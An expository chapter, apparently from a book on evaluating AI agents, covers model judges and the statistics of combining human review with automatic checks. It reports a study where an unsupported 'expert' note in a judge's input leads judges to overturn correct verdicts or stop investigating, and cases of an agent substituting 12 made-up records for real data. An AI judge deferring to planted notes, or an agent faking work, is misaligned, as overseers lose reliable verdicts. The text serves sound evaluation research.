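The SkillsVote results include a real case of dropped runs. OpenAI's risk review blocked GPT-5.5 from four of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, including one on recovering a password, so Liu and colleagues averaged over the other 85. The score of 80.7% would be between 77.1% and 81.6% on the full set, depending on how many of the blocked tasks the model would have completed. Comparisons between GPT-5.5 with and without a library are still fair because both leave out the same four tasks, but comparisons with a model that attempted all 89 are not. A blocked task is a failure for a user who needs to recover a password, so 77.1%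 is the more realistic score.

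## Can another model give the verdict?

A developer needed only a few minutes to settle three of the clinic's four goals. A company whose agents finish thousands of tasks a day can't spend that long on each one, so it may give the work to a second model, as SkillsVote does when a model assigns its labels. Such a model judge may have any of three jobs:

- gathering evidence from the environment, such as submitting the form and looking for the new row;
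- applying a written rubric, meaning a list of criteria, such as whether the page gives the clinic's opening hours;
- predicting what a person would prefer, such as which of two pages patients would trust more.

A judge that looks for evidence in the wrong place can correct the mistake by checking again. But looking at the page again won't correct a wrong prediction about patients' trust, because the answer depends on the patients. A judge can therefore be good at gathering evidence and poor at predicting preferences.

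### Judges that inspect the environment

In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools make a judge more accurate. They collected 516 finished runs on 155 tasks involving web research, files, databases and office programs. For all tasks except web research, they replayed the agent's actions to recreate the final state, which the judge could inspect by running queries, opening files or clicking. They also had the same models judge from the recorded run alone.

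They scored the judges by

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R},$$

where $P$ is the share of the judge's acceptances that are right and $R$ is the share of successful runs that it accepts. Tools raised the score from 59.0% to 72.4% for GPT-5 mini and from 64.5% to 77.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-5 mini gained 31 points on presentations but less than 2 on databases. More rounds of interaction also helped, whereas more reasoning did not do so reliably.

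These scores are less impressive than they look. If half of the runs succeeded, a judge that accepted every run would score 67% ($P = 0.5$, $R = 1$), while GPT-5 without tools scored only 61.0%. Tools also don't always make up for a weaker model. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher without tools (75.1%) than GPT-5 mini did with them.

The benchmark doesn't test judgments of taste, because Shi and colleagues removed office tasks with subjective elements. Most of the correct answers came from checkers or human annotators. For nine of the web research tasks, they came from a majority vote of six models, so on those tasks the benchmark partly measures whether judges agree with other judges.

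### Learning where to look

Tools help only if the judge knows what to check. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained a judge to choose its own checks. The judge reads the task, the agent's actions and the latest screenshots, then writes a list of checks and marks each one satisfied, violated or unresolved. The verdict is failure if any check is violated, success if all are satisfied, and uncertain otherwise. When the verdict is uncertain, a second model, the probe, operates the live application to investigate the unresolved checks. The judge can use the probe at most twice per run.

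One task required speaker notes on every slide of a presentation. An untrained judge, GPT-5.4, prompted the probe to compare all the slides and never reached a verdict. The trained judge prompted the probe to look for a slide without notes, and one such slide was enough to establish failure.

The trained judge agreed with executable checkers on an average of 74.1% of runs across desktop, phone and web tasks. Untrained judges, from a model with 4 billion parameters up to GPT-5.4, averaged 68% to 70%. The trained judge has 4 billion parameters, so it should be much cheaper to run than GPT-5.4. On desktop tasks it scored 82.0% and GPT-5.4 scored 81.9%, so its lead comes from the phone and web tasks, which had only 100 runs each.

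The probe made a clear difference. Without it, the trained judge's agreement on desktop tasks fell to 74.1%.

Wang and colleagues count an uncertain verdict as a disagreement, so some of GPT-5.4's shortfall may come from verdicts it left open. During training, they gave unresolved verdicts the lowest reward, below wrong ones. This is reasonable for a judge that has to supply a yes-or-no reward for training another agent, but it teaches the judge to guess, which is a problem when its verdicts go into a permanent record.

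Wang and colleagues used the judge to provide rewards for training an agent, which improved slightly. The share of 280 tasks that the agent solved at least once in four attempts rose from 43.9% to 47.1%, a gain of nine tasks. The gain was five tasks when the rewards came from the untrained version of the same judge.

### Did the agent act well, and is the task done?

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, built a judge that gives two verdicts on agents that use websites. It writes a rubric for the task, selects the screenshots most relevant to each criterion and scores the run. The process score measures how well the agent acted:

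$$r_{\text{process}} = \frac{\text{points earned}}{\text{points available}},$$

counting only the criteria that apply. The outcome is a yes or no to the question of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

If an agent finds the right product but a login page stops it from buying, it can get full marks for process even though the user doesn't get the product. On one set of 597 web tasks, an agent based on GPT-5 passed on process in 63.5% of runs but on outcome in only 39.9%. The process score is useful for improving the agent, but the user cares about the outcome.

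Judging the outcome also involves predicting people's preferences. Rosset and colleagues assume that a user who asked for a table through Resy would accept a booking through OpenTable, and that few users would mind if an agent rounded $5.95 to $6. They assume that users would object to a warranty they hadn't asked for. These are sensible guesses, but a user with credit to spend at Resy would object to the OpenTable booking, and screenshots wouldn't show that the user had this credit.

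Some of the judge's early rubrics contained requirements the user had never stated, and some penalised the same mistake several times. When the model wrote the rubric and scored the run in a single request, it fitted the criteria to what the agent had done. The final version of the judge therefore writes the rubric before it receives the run.

On 106 runs labelled by outside annotators, the judge agreed with people on the outcome at a kappa of 0.58, a measure that corrects for chance agreement. The annotators agreed with each other at 0.53 to 0.57. The judge did slightly better on 140 runs labelled in-house, with a kappa of 0.64, but the team had used those runs to develop the judge.

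The judge was more likely to reject good work than to accept bad work. On the outside set, it rejected 31% of the runs that people had called successful and accepted 8% of those they had called failures. Even so, its passes were not very reliable. The published figures imply that only about 17% of the runs were successful, so nearly four in ten of the runs it accepted were ones people had called failures.

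Rosset and colleagues compare their judge with WebVoyager's older judge, which accepted 60% of the failures in the outside set. Part of the difference between the two judges comes from the underlying model. When they ran the older judge on GPT-5.2, the model their own judge uses, its false acceptance rate fell to 28%.

Others use rubrics where tests are missing or can't cover the goal. In a method Scale Labs describes, an agent explores a software project and writes a rubric, and a separate judge scores code changes against it without running tests. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2026) train models with rubric scores in medicine and science, where a good answer often has to meet several criteria. A rubric makes a verdict easier to question because a reader can see which criterion failed. But each score is still the judge's interpretation unless the judge points to evidence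 others can check.

In the study by Rosset and colleagues, the outside annotators judged each run twice, first alone and then after seeing the model's verdict and rubric scores. They changed 16.6% of their outcome judgements, nearly always from success to failure. The model's output may have revealed failures they had missed, or they may have deferred to it.

### One false note

Model judges can defer too, even when they have gathered the evidence themselves. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges on five datasets. Each judge had the agent's full trajectory and could check the result, for example by running code, querying a database or searching the web. It judged every run three times, and the majority verdict counted.

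Brown and colleagues then repeated the three runs with a sentence added to the judge's instructions. The sentence said, without giving evidence, that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite verdict. The table shows how often this turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, according to each task's checker.

| Judge | Databases | Files | Web research | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified | All runs |
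|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48% | 40% | 36% | 39% | 37% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 10% | 27% | 18% | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3-235B | 77% | 57% | 14% | 33% | 12% | 24% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 48% | 29% | 6% | 14% | 36% | 28% |

The study's headline figure, "up to 40%", matches the average of Opus 4.7's rates on the five datasets. The highest single rate is 77%, but it is based on only 47 verdicts.

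Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without the note, at 76.3%. With a false note on every run it had judged correctly, its accuracy would fall to 47.0%, the lowest of the four. Sonnet 4.6's accuracy would fall only from 74.7% to 66.8%. Opus 4.7 would therefore have ranked first in an accuracy test without false notes, even though it was the easiest judge to mislead.

Brown and colleagues suggest that judges change their verdicts less often when they can verify the result directly, as with the executable tests for SWE-bench Verified. The average rate there was 22%, compared with 50% for databases and 34% for files. But the rate was 21% for web research, which has no tests to run, and two judges reversed more than a third of their correct verdicts on SWE-bench Verified. Sonnet 4.6's rate of 3% may partly reflect a preference for its own work, because it had produced those runs. Brown and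 colleagues did not measure how verifiable each dataset was, so this is weak evidence that tests make judges less likely to change their verdicts.

### Why the judges changed their verdicts

To explain the harmful changes, Brown and colleagues had three models, including Opus 4.7 itself, compare each changed run with the same judge's run without the note. In 67% of Sonnet 4.6's cases and 75% of Opus's, the judge had investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the supposed expert.

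In one of these cases, an agent had copied 200 customer records into a database. Whether or not it was given the note, the judge found all 200 new rows and confirmed that the required fields were correct. It passed the run with a confidence of 0.99 without the note. When given the note, it wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but then added "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence" and failed the run.

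The two smaller judges more often stopped looking too early or invented a reason for the new verdict. Stopping early can hide a serious failure. In another database task, the agent analysed 12 made-up employees instead of about 300,000 real ones. Without a note, the judge counted the rows in the real tables and discovered this. When told in a note that the work was complete, the judge never queried those tables and gave the run 95 out of 100 for completeness.

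Three people also classified 97 of the harmful changes without seeing the models' explanations. They attributed 73% to deference, so the models' classifications aren't the only evidence for the pattern.

Asking a judge to investigate more may not help. The two Claude judges gave in more often in runs where they took more steps. The extra steps may not be the cause, since a conflict between the note and the evidence could lead a judge to keep checking.

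In a separate test on Sonnet 4.6, confident notes had more effect than hedged ones, and notes attributed to a domain expert had more effect than notes attributed to another model. The expert's note overturned an average of 31% of correct verdicts, but even a remark from someone who had "only skimmed" the work overturned 11%. Part of that 11% may be ordinary variation between runs.

The best remedy was one line telling the judge that earlier reviews might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion. With this line, Sonnet 4.6 changed 5% of its correct verdicts to wrong ones, down from 18%. But the line also made helpful notes less effective. Notes favoring the correct verdict fixed 30% of the judge's wrong verdicts without the line and only 12% with it. Brown and colleagues see this as a reason not to make judges ignore all earlier opinions. The loss is smaller than it seems,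 though, because only about a third of helpful changes came from better investigation.

It seems safer to keep earlier verdicts out of the judge's input and compare them with its verdict afterwards. It may also be safer to leave out the agent's own claim that it has finished, as the results for VisualBench's independent critics hinted. In the test on Sonnet 4.6, a note inserted into the trajectory still had a considerable effect, roughly half that of a note in the instructions.

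### Predicting what developers prefer

A database query can't show which of two programs a developer would rather use. Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 model judges on real choices of this kind in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*. Developers had chosen between two code completions in their editor, two answers in a chat or two edits they had requested. The study included about 500 pairs of each kind. The judges saw each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time.

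The best judges beat the 50% expected from guessing by 6 to 18 percentage points. That margin counts only pairs on which the judge gave the same answer in both orders. The published scores imply how many pairs that was:

| Kind of choice | Best judge | Agreement with the developer | Pairs with a consistent answer | Other people's agreement with the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.1% | 82% | 83.3% |
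| Edits | Skywork Critic | 56.1% | 57% | 66.7% |
| Chat | Atla Selene 1 | 67.4% | 36% | 70.0% |

Atla Selene 1, a model built for judging, has almost the same agreement in chat as the human annotators, but the two figures aren't comparable because Selene gave a consistent answer on only about a third of the pairs. The human figures are also rough, because they come from 30 pairs of each kind. But they show that nobody should expect a judge to reach 100% agreement, since other people often fail to predict what a particular developer will choose.

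Some of the judges' mistakes were systematic. In chat, they gave too much weight to explanations and too little to details specific to the developer's problem. For completions and edits, they undervalued clear and explicit code. In one pair, the developer chose a completion with an explicit starting case, but five of the eight judges that answered consistently preferred a shorter version that left it implicit.

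With tools, GPT-5 mini scored 82% on spreadsheet tasks in AJ-Bench. In this study, it matched the developer's choice of code edit in only 53.8% of the pairs it judged consistently. The two measures differ, so the size of the gap means little, but its direction makes sense because a model can open a spreadsheet to check a total, while no tool can show it which edit a developer wants. GPT-5's 91% agreement with people in the InfiniteWeb comparisons came from an easier task, because a reference picture showed what the result should look like.

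Mittal and colleagues tested judges from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may predict preferences better. Showing that a newer model gathers evidence well would not be enough to show that it predicts preferences better.

### Learning from what people keep

A judge can also learn from what people do with an agent's work. OpenHands (2026), which makes a coding agent, trained a critic on records of real sessions. The main outcomes it used were whether the agent's code stayed in the project (code survival) and whether the project merged the pull request. Code survival was available for only about 4% of the segments into which OpenHands divided the sessions, and merge decisions for only about 6%.

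The critic also learns from the remaining segments by predicting 24 features of the agent's behaviour that are visible in the record, such as insufficient testing. OpenHands found that these features help predict the real outcomes, although the most useful ones can differ between benchmarks and everyday use.

Like the clinic's decision to keep or change its page, both outcomes are only indirect signs of what people think of the work. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) reports that, on the part of SWE-bench where reranking was possible, choosing the attempt the critic scored highest out of eight raised the success rate by 15.9 points over a random choice. Code that people keep and code that passes tests evidently share some features, so the two kinds of judging overlap.

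OpenHands shows users the critic's output as a probability of success and calls the feature highly experimental. If the user turns on automatic refinement, a score below 60% makes the agent review its work, up to three times by default. This is a sensible way to use an uncertain judge, since a wrong score only wastes some computing, provided the agent doesn't damage good work while revising it. Treating every score above 60% as a success would be riskier.

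### How to record a model's verdict

In the case of the 200 customer records, the judge observed correctly but gave the wrong verdict. If the evaluation record included the query and its result, anyone could compare them with the task and see that the agent had copied every row, which the judge's "no" alone would not show.

A model's verdict can count as environment evidence when it cites an observation that someone else could reproduce and that shows whether the agent met the goal. The record should include the steps the model took, the version of the work it inspected and what it found. Without such an observation, the verdict is a prediction of what a human reviewer would say, and whether the agent succeeded stays uncertain until a person reviews the work or someone runs a suitable check.

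For the clinic's page, a judge might write any of these comments:

| Model's comment | Judge source | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| "At a width of 390 pixels, the Submit button starts at pixel 412." | Environment | Failure |
| "I submitted a test patient, and this query returns the new row." | Environment | Success |
| "The form appears to work." | None yet | Uncertain |
| "Patients would probably find the page trustworthy." | Human, review missing | Uncertain |

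When a judge applies a rubric, each criterion needs its own entry, because a total score would not show whether a given criterion rests on a measurement or on the judge's opinion.

The judge's predictions are worth keeping in a separate column, with their probabilities. Once people have reviewed some of the same work, the clinic can compare their verdicts with the predictions to see how often the judge is wrong.

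## How much human review do automatic checks need?

An evaluator can run an automatic check, such as a set of tests or a model judge, on all the work and have people review a random sample. Comparing the two sets of verdicts on the sample shows how often the check is wrong, and the evaluator can also use the comparison to correct the overall success rate.

### Correcting a pass rate

The simplest version puts passes and failures in separate groups, or strata, and draws a random sample from each. Let $W_{\text{pass}}$ and $W_{\text{fail}}$ be the shares of all runs that passed and failed, and let $m_{\text{pass}}$ and $m_{\text{fail}}$ be the shares that people accepted in the two samples. The stratified estimate of the success rate is

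$$\hat p = W_{\text{pass}}\,m_{\text{pass}} + W_{\text{fail}}\,m_{\text{fail}}.$$

Its standard error, which measures how far chance in the sampling typically moves the estimate, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{W_{\text{pass}}^2\,\frac{m_{\text{pass}}(1-m_{\text{pass}})}{n_{\text{pass}}} + W_{\text{fail}}^2\,\frac{m_{\text{fail}}(1-m_{\text{fail}})}{n_{\text{fail}}}},$$

where $n_{\text{pass}}$ and $n_{\text{fail}}$ are the numbers of reviews in each group.

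Take an invented example. A company's agent attempts 1,000 coding tasks, and 700 of the results pass the tests. People accept 52 of 100 randomly chosen passes and 3 of 60 randomly chosen failures. The estimate is

$$0.70 \times 0.52 + 0.30 \times 0.05 = 0.379,$$

or 37.9%, with a standard error of about 3.6 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 45%, so the raw pass rate of 70% is far too high. The sample suggests that about 336 of the 700 passes were unacceptable and about 15 of the 300 failures were good work.

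### How many reviews do the tests save?

The company could have ignored the tests and reviewed 160 runs chosen at random from all 1,000. With a success rate of 37.9%, the standard error would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.379 \times 0.621}{160}} = 0.038,$$

or about 3.8 points. The tests therefore improved the precision very little. Matching 3.6 points without them would take about 182 reviews, so they saved 22.

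Random sampling removes the bias because the reviewed passes represent all passes and the reviewed failures represent all failures, whatever mistakes the tests make. The tests help only by sorting the runs into groups with different acceptance rates. That help was limited in this example because people rejected almost half of the passes. If people had accepted 95% of the passes and 5% of the failures, the same 160 reviews would have given a standard error of 1.7 points. Matching that precision without the tests would take about 700 reviews.

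Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for the saving. If people review $n$ of $N$ runs at random, their reviews are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 - \rho^2\left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)}$$

reviews without the automatic check. Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the check's verdicts and people's. In the invented example $\rho^2$ is about 0.20, so 160 randomly chosen reviews are worth about 192. They would be worth 241 if $\rho^2$ were 0.4 and 488 if it were 0.8.

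Arawjo concludes from simulations that a model judge becomes worth using at a $\rho^2$ of about 0.4 and isn't worth using below about 0.2. The tests in the example are at about 0.2, but they cost almost nothing to run, so even a small saving may justify using them.

Even a judge that agrees closely with people needs the correction. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a judge whose pass/fail verdicts agreed with people's at a kappa of 0.81 still produced false findings about 37% of the time when its scores weren't corrected, rather than the 5% expected. This is probably because, with enough scores, a small bias in favour of one system looks like a real difference.

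Running the automatic check on more work also has a limited benefit. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) considers a study that would need 200 human reviews without a model judge. If $\rho^2$ is 0.7, then 100 reviews are enough when the judge rates 400 items, and 65 are enough when it rates 2,000. However many items the judge rates, the study needs at least 60 human reviews, which is 200 × (1 − 0.7).

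### Prediction-powered inference

The stratified estimate works when the automatic check sorts runs into a few groups. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a more general method, which also works with scores and can estimate other quantities, such as medians. It builds on older techniques from survey sampling. For a success rate, the estimate can take the form

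$$\hat p = \bar Y_n + \lambda\left(\bar f_N - \bar f_n\right).$$

$\bar Y_n$ is the average human verdict in the sample, $\bar f_n$ is the average automatic verdict on the same runs, and $\bar f_N$ is the average automatic verdict on the unreviewed runs. If the sample happens to have a higher share of automatic passes than the unreviewed runs, the term in brackets is negative and lowers the estimate. The weight $\lambda$ controls the size of this adjustment.

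Angelopoulos and colleagues' original method sets $\lambda$ to 1, which can make the estimate less precise than human reviews alone. In the invented example, with 160 reviews drawn at random from all the runs, the standard error would be about 4.2 points, compared with 3.8 with human reviews alone, because the tests are wrong so often that a full adjustment adds more noise than it removes. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by choosing $\lambda$ from the data. The best value in the example is about 0.39, which lowers the standard error to 3.5 points.

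### Savings in real evaluations

Merad, Martinon and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, tried these methods on 568 conversations with AI assistants. Experts had already labelled each conversation as safe or risky, so the true rate was known. Claude Sonnet 4.6, used as the judge, labelled about 65.5% of them risky, 13 percentage points above the true rate. Merad and colleagues then hid all but 100 of the experts' labels and combined those 100 with the judge's verdicts. The combined estimate was as precise as one based on 143 to 157 expert labels alone. The correlation between the judge's and experts' labels was 0.59, so $\rho^2$ was about 0.35, and Arawjo's formula gives a similar equivalent of about 140 expert labels.

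A model judge did much better in an audit in *CUA-Universe* (2026), a paper on agents that use desktop applications. For each of 16 applications, people reviewed 30 runs that the judge had accepted and 30 that it had rejected, without seeing its scores. They found that 475 of the 480 accepted runs and 25 of the 480 rejected runs were full successes. If the judge had accepted half of all runs, $\rho^2$ would be about 0.88, and reviewing 160 of 1,000 runs and using the judge's verdicts on all of them would give as precise an estimate as about 610 reviews alone. The reviewers judged whether a task was complete, not whether they liked the result, which probably made their verdicts easier to predict.

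*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows that when two systems are compared, the share of human reviews an automatic check saves is roughly the squared correlation between the differences in the systems' human scores and the differences in their automatic scores. A check can therefore be good at separating easy tasks from hard ones and still save few reviews when comparing two agents.

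The savings in human labels may also shrink as agents improve. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites a theoretical result that when a judge is only as accurate as the model it evaluates, correcting the judge's errors can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

### Does every agent need its own sample?

A company can measure a check's error rates once and reuse them in the earlier formula for each new agent only if those rates stay the same. Suppose a check accepts 10% of wrong work and rejects 20% of correct work. A new agent succeeds on 60% of its runs, but the runs are longer, and the check rejects half of the agent's correct work while still accepting 10% of its wrong work. The check then passes 34% of the runs, and the formula with the old error rates gives an estimated success rate of 34%, well below the true 60%.

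A model judge's error rates can change with the length of a run. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three model judges on web tasks. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of runs but only 18% to 48% among the longest. In a partly simulated test with four agents, Ameur and colleagues found that reusing one set of error rates biased an agent's estimated success rate by as much as 24.5 points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 repetitions. When humans reviewed a random sample of each agent's runs, the largest bias was below 0.3 points.

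Human review of a random sample keeps the estimate reliable even when the automatic judges fail badly. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested judges that were biased, shared most of their errors, or all failed on the same 8% of items. The intervals stayed valid in every case because their validity depends on the random reviews. The judges' quality affects only how many reviews are needed.

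### Dividing the reviews

For the most precise estimate, reviews should go where there are many runs and people's verdicts vary. The best number for each group is proportional to

$$W\sqrt{m(1-m)},$$

a rule known as Neyman allocation. In the invented example, the passes form the larger group and people accept only about half of them, so most reviews should go there.

| Use of 160 reviews | Standard error | Worth without the tests | Chance of finding no false rejection |
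|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, tests ignored | 3.8 points | 160 reviews | 9% |
| 100 passes, 60 failures | 3.6 points | 182 reviews | 5% |
| 112 passes, 48 failures (in proportion to group size) | 3.4 points | 199 reviews | 9% |
| 135 passes, 25 failures (Neyman allocation) | 3.3 points | 219 reviews | 28% |

The last column assumes that 5% of the failures are good work. With the most precise split, reviewers would find no false rejections more than a quarter of the time, so a company that also wants to repair its tests has reason to review more failures than the rule suggests. Even if reviewers check 60 failures and find that 5% are good work, the true share could be from about 2% to 14%.

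The same rule assigns more reviews to the kinds of runs on which a model judge predicts people's verdicts poorly. In one of Kim's examples, 1,000 items fall into two equal groups, with a $\rho^2$ of 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. The best plan uses 33 reviews in the first group and 61 in the second, 94 in total. Reviewing both groups at the same rate would take about 101 for the same precision, so the gain is small. A plan that puts most of the reviews in the wrong group, with 150 in the first and 45 in the second, takes 195 reviews and is no more precise than the best plan.

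Nobody knows beforehand where people's verdicts will vary. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested allocating human reviews according to a model's confidence, using data that people had already labelled in full. Part of the data came from 19 systems that answer questions and cite evidence. The effect on mean squared error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase, compared with reviewing each score group in proportion to its size. In the worst case, the model's confidence was near 100% for its highest-scoring group, so the rule cut that group's reviews from 25 to 5, even though people accepted only 77% of the group's answers.

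Liu, Zou and colleagues recommend starting with five to ten groups of cases, divided by automatic score, or fewer groups when reviews are scarce, and sampling from each group for human review in proportion to its size. With ten groups, the best further linear correction reduced the squared error by only 1% to 5%. A team with labelled data from similar work can test whether sampling some groups out of proportion to their size would work better.

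Some runs may also need more frequent review because errors in them would be more costly. For example, a company might check every refund over $1,000 and a random one in twenty of the smaller ones. To estimate the overall success rate, it would count each reviewed small refund twenty times. Otherwise, large refunds would be overrepresented in the estimate.

### When to use several reviewers

To estimate an overall acceptance rate with a fixed number of reviews, it is usually better to spread them across different runs, because a second review of one run adds no information about the others. Having several people review the same run is worthwhile when reviewers often disagree or when the verdict on that run matters. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), two to four people judged each run of a phone agent. They agreed 88.4% of the time on average and resolved their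 disagreements by discussion. Discussion suits disagreements about whether a task is finished, but it may hide real differences in taste. Merad and colleagues list disagreement among experts as an open problem for their method.

A second review is especially useful when a reviewer has accepted work that failed the automatic check. If reviewers wrongly accept 3% of bad work, one or two of the three failures judged good in the invented example could be mistakes. Rechecking acceptances alone can only lower the estimate of how many failures are good work, so some randomly chosen rejections also need a second review. The second reviewer shouldn't know the first verdict or the result of the check.

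### Why not review only the doubtful cases?

Many companies prefer to have people review only the runs where a model judge's confidence is low. This is a good way to find mistakes to fix, but those reviews can't show how often the high-confidence verdicts are wrong.

In the invented example, suppose the judge marks 140 of the 700 passes as doubtful. People would accept 56 of these (40%) and 308 of the other 560 (55%), which is still 52% of all passes. If people review only the doubtful passes and the company trusts the tests on everything else, it counts 56 + 560 successes and reports 61.6%. If it instead assumes that people would accept the other passes at the same 40% rate, it reports 28%. Both figures are far from 37.9%, even though people have reviewed every doubtful pass.

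Reviewers can correct this by also checking random samples of both the confident passes and the failures, then weighting each group's results by its share of all runs. They can still review every doubtful case, as long as every other run has a known, nonzero chance of review. Arawjo calls random selection "not optional" for the same reason.

### When is the sample large enough?

Halving the standard error takes about four times as many reviews when the sample is a small part of the work. The formulas become unreliable for very small samples. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each system under comparison, and Merad and colleagues suggest about 50 per group for standard intervals. Treating related tasks as independent can also produce false differences between systems. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems on 400 tasks from 40 software projects. They found a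 false difference in 18.8% of the simulations when they treated the tasks as independent, compared with 3.5% when they grouped tasks by project.

A company should also decide the number of reviews in advance. If it recalculates the interval after every review and stops when the result looks convincing, it is more likely to stop on a lucky or unlucky streak. Ameur and colleagues simulated this kind of monitoring over 3,000 runs. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of the simulations. Intervals designed for repeated checking did so in 99.5%, but they were wider. A company that wants to be able to stop early therefore has to accept a less precise estimate or do more reviews.
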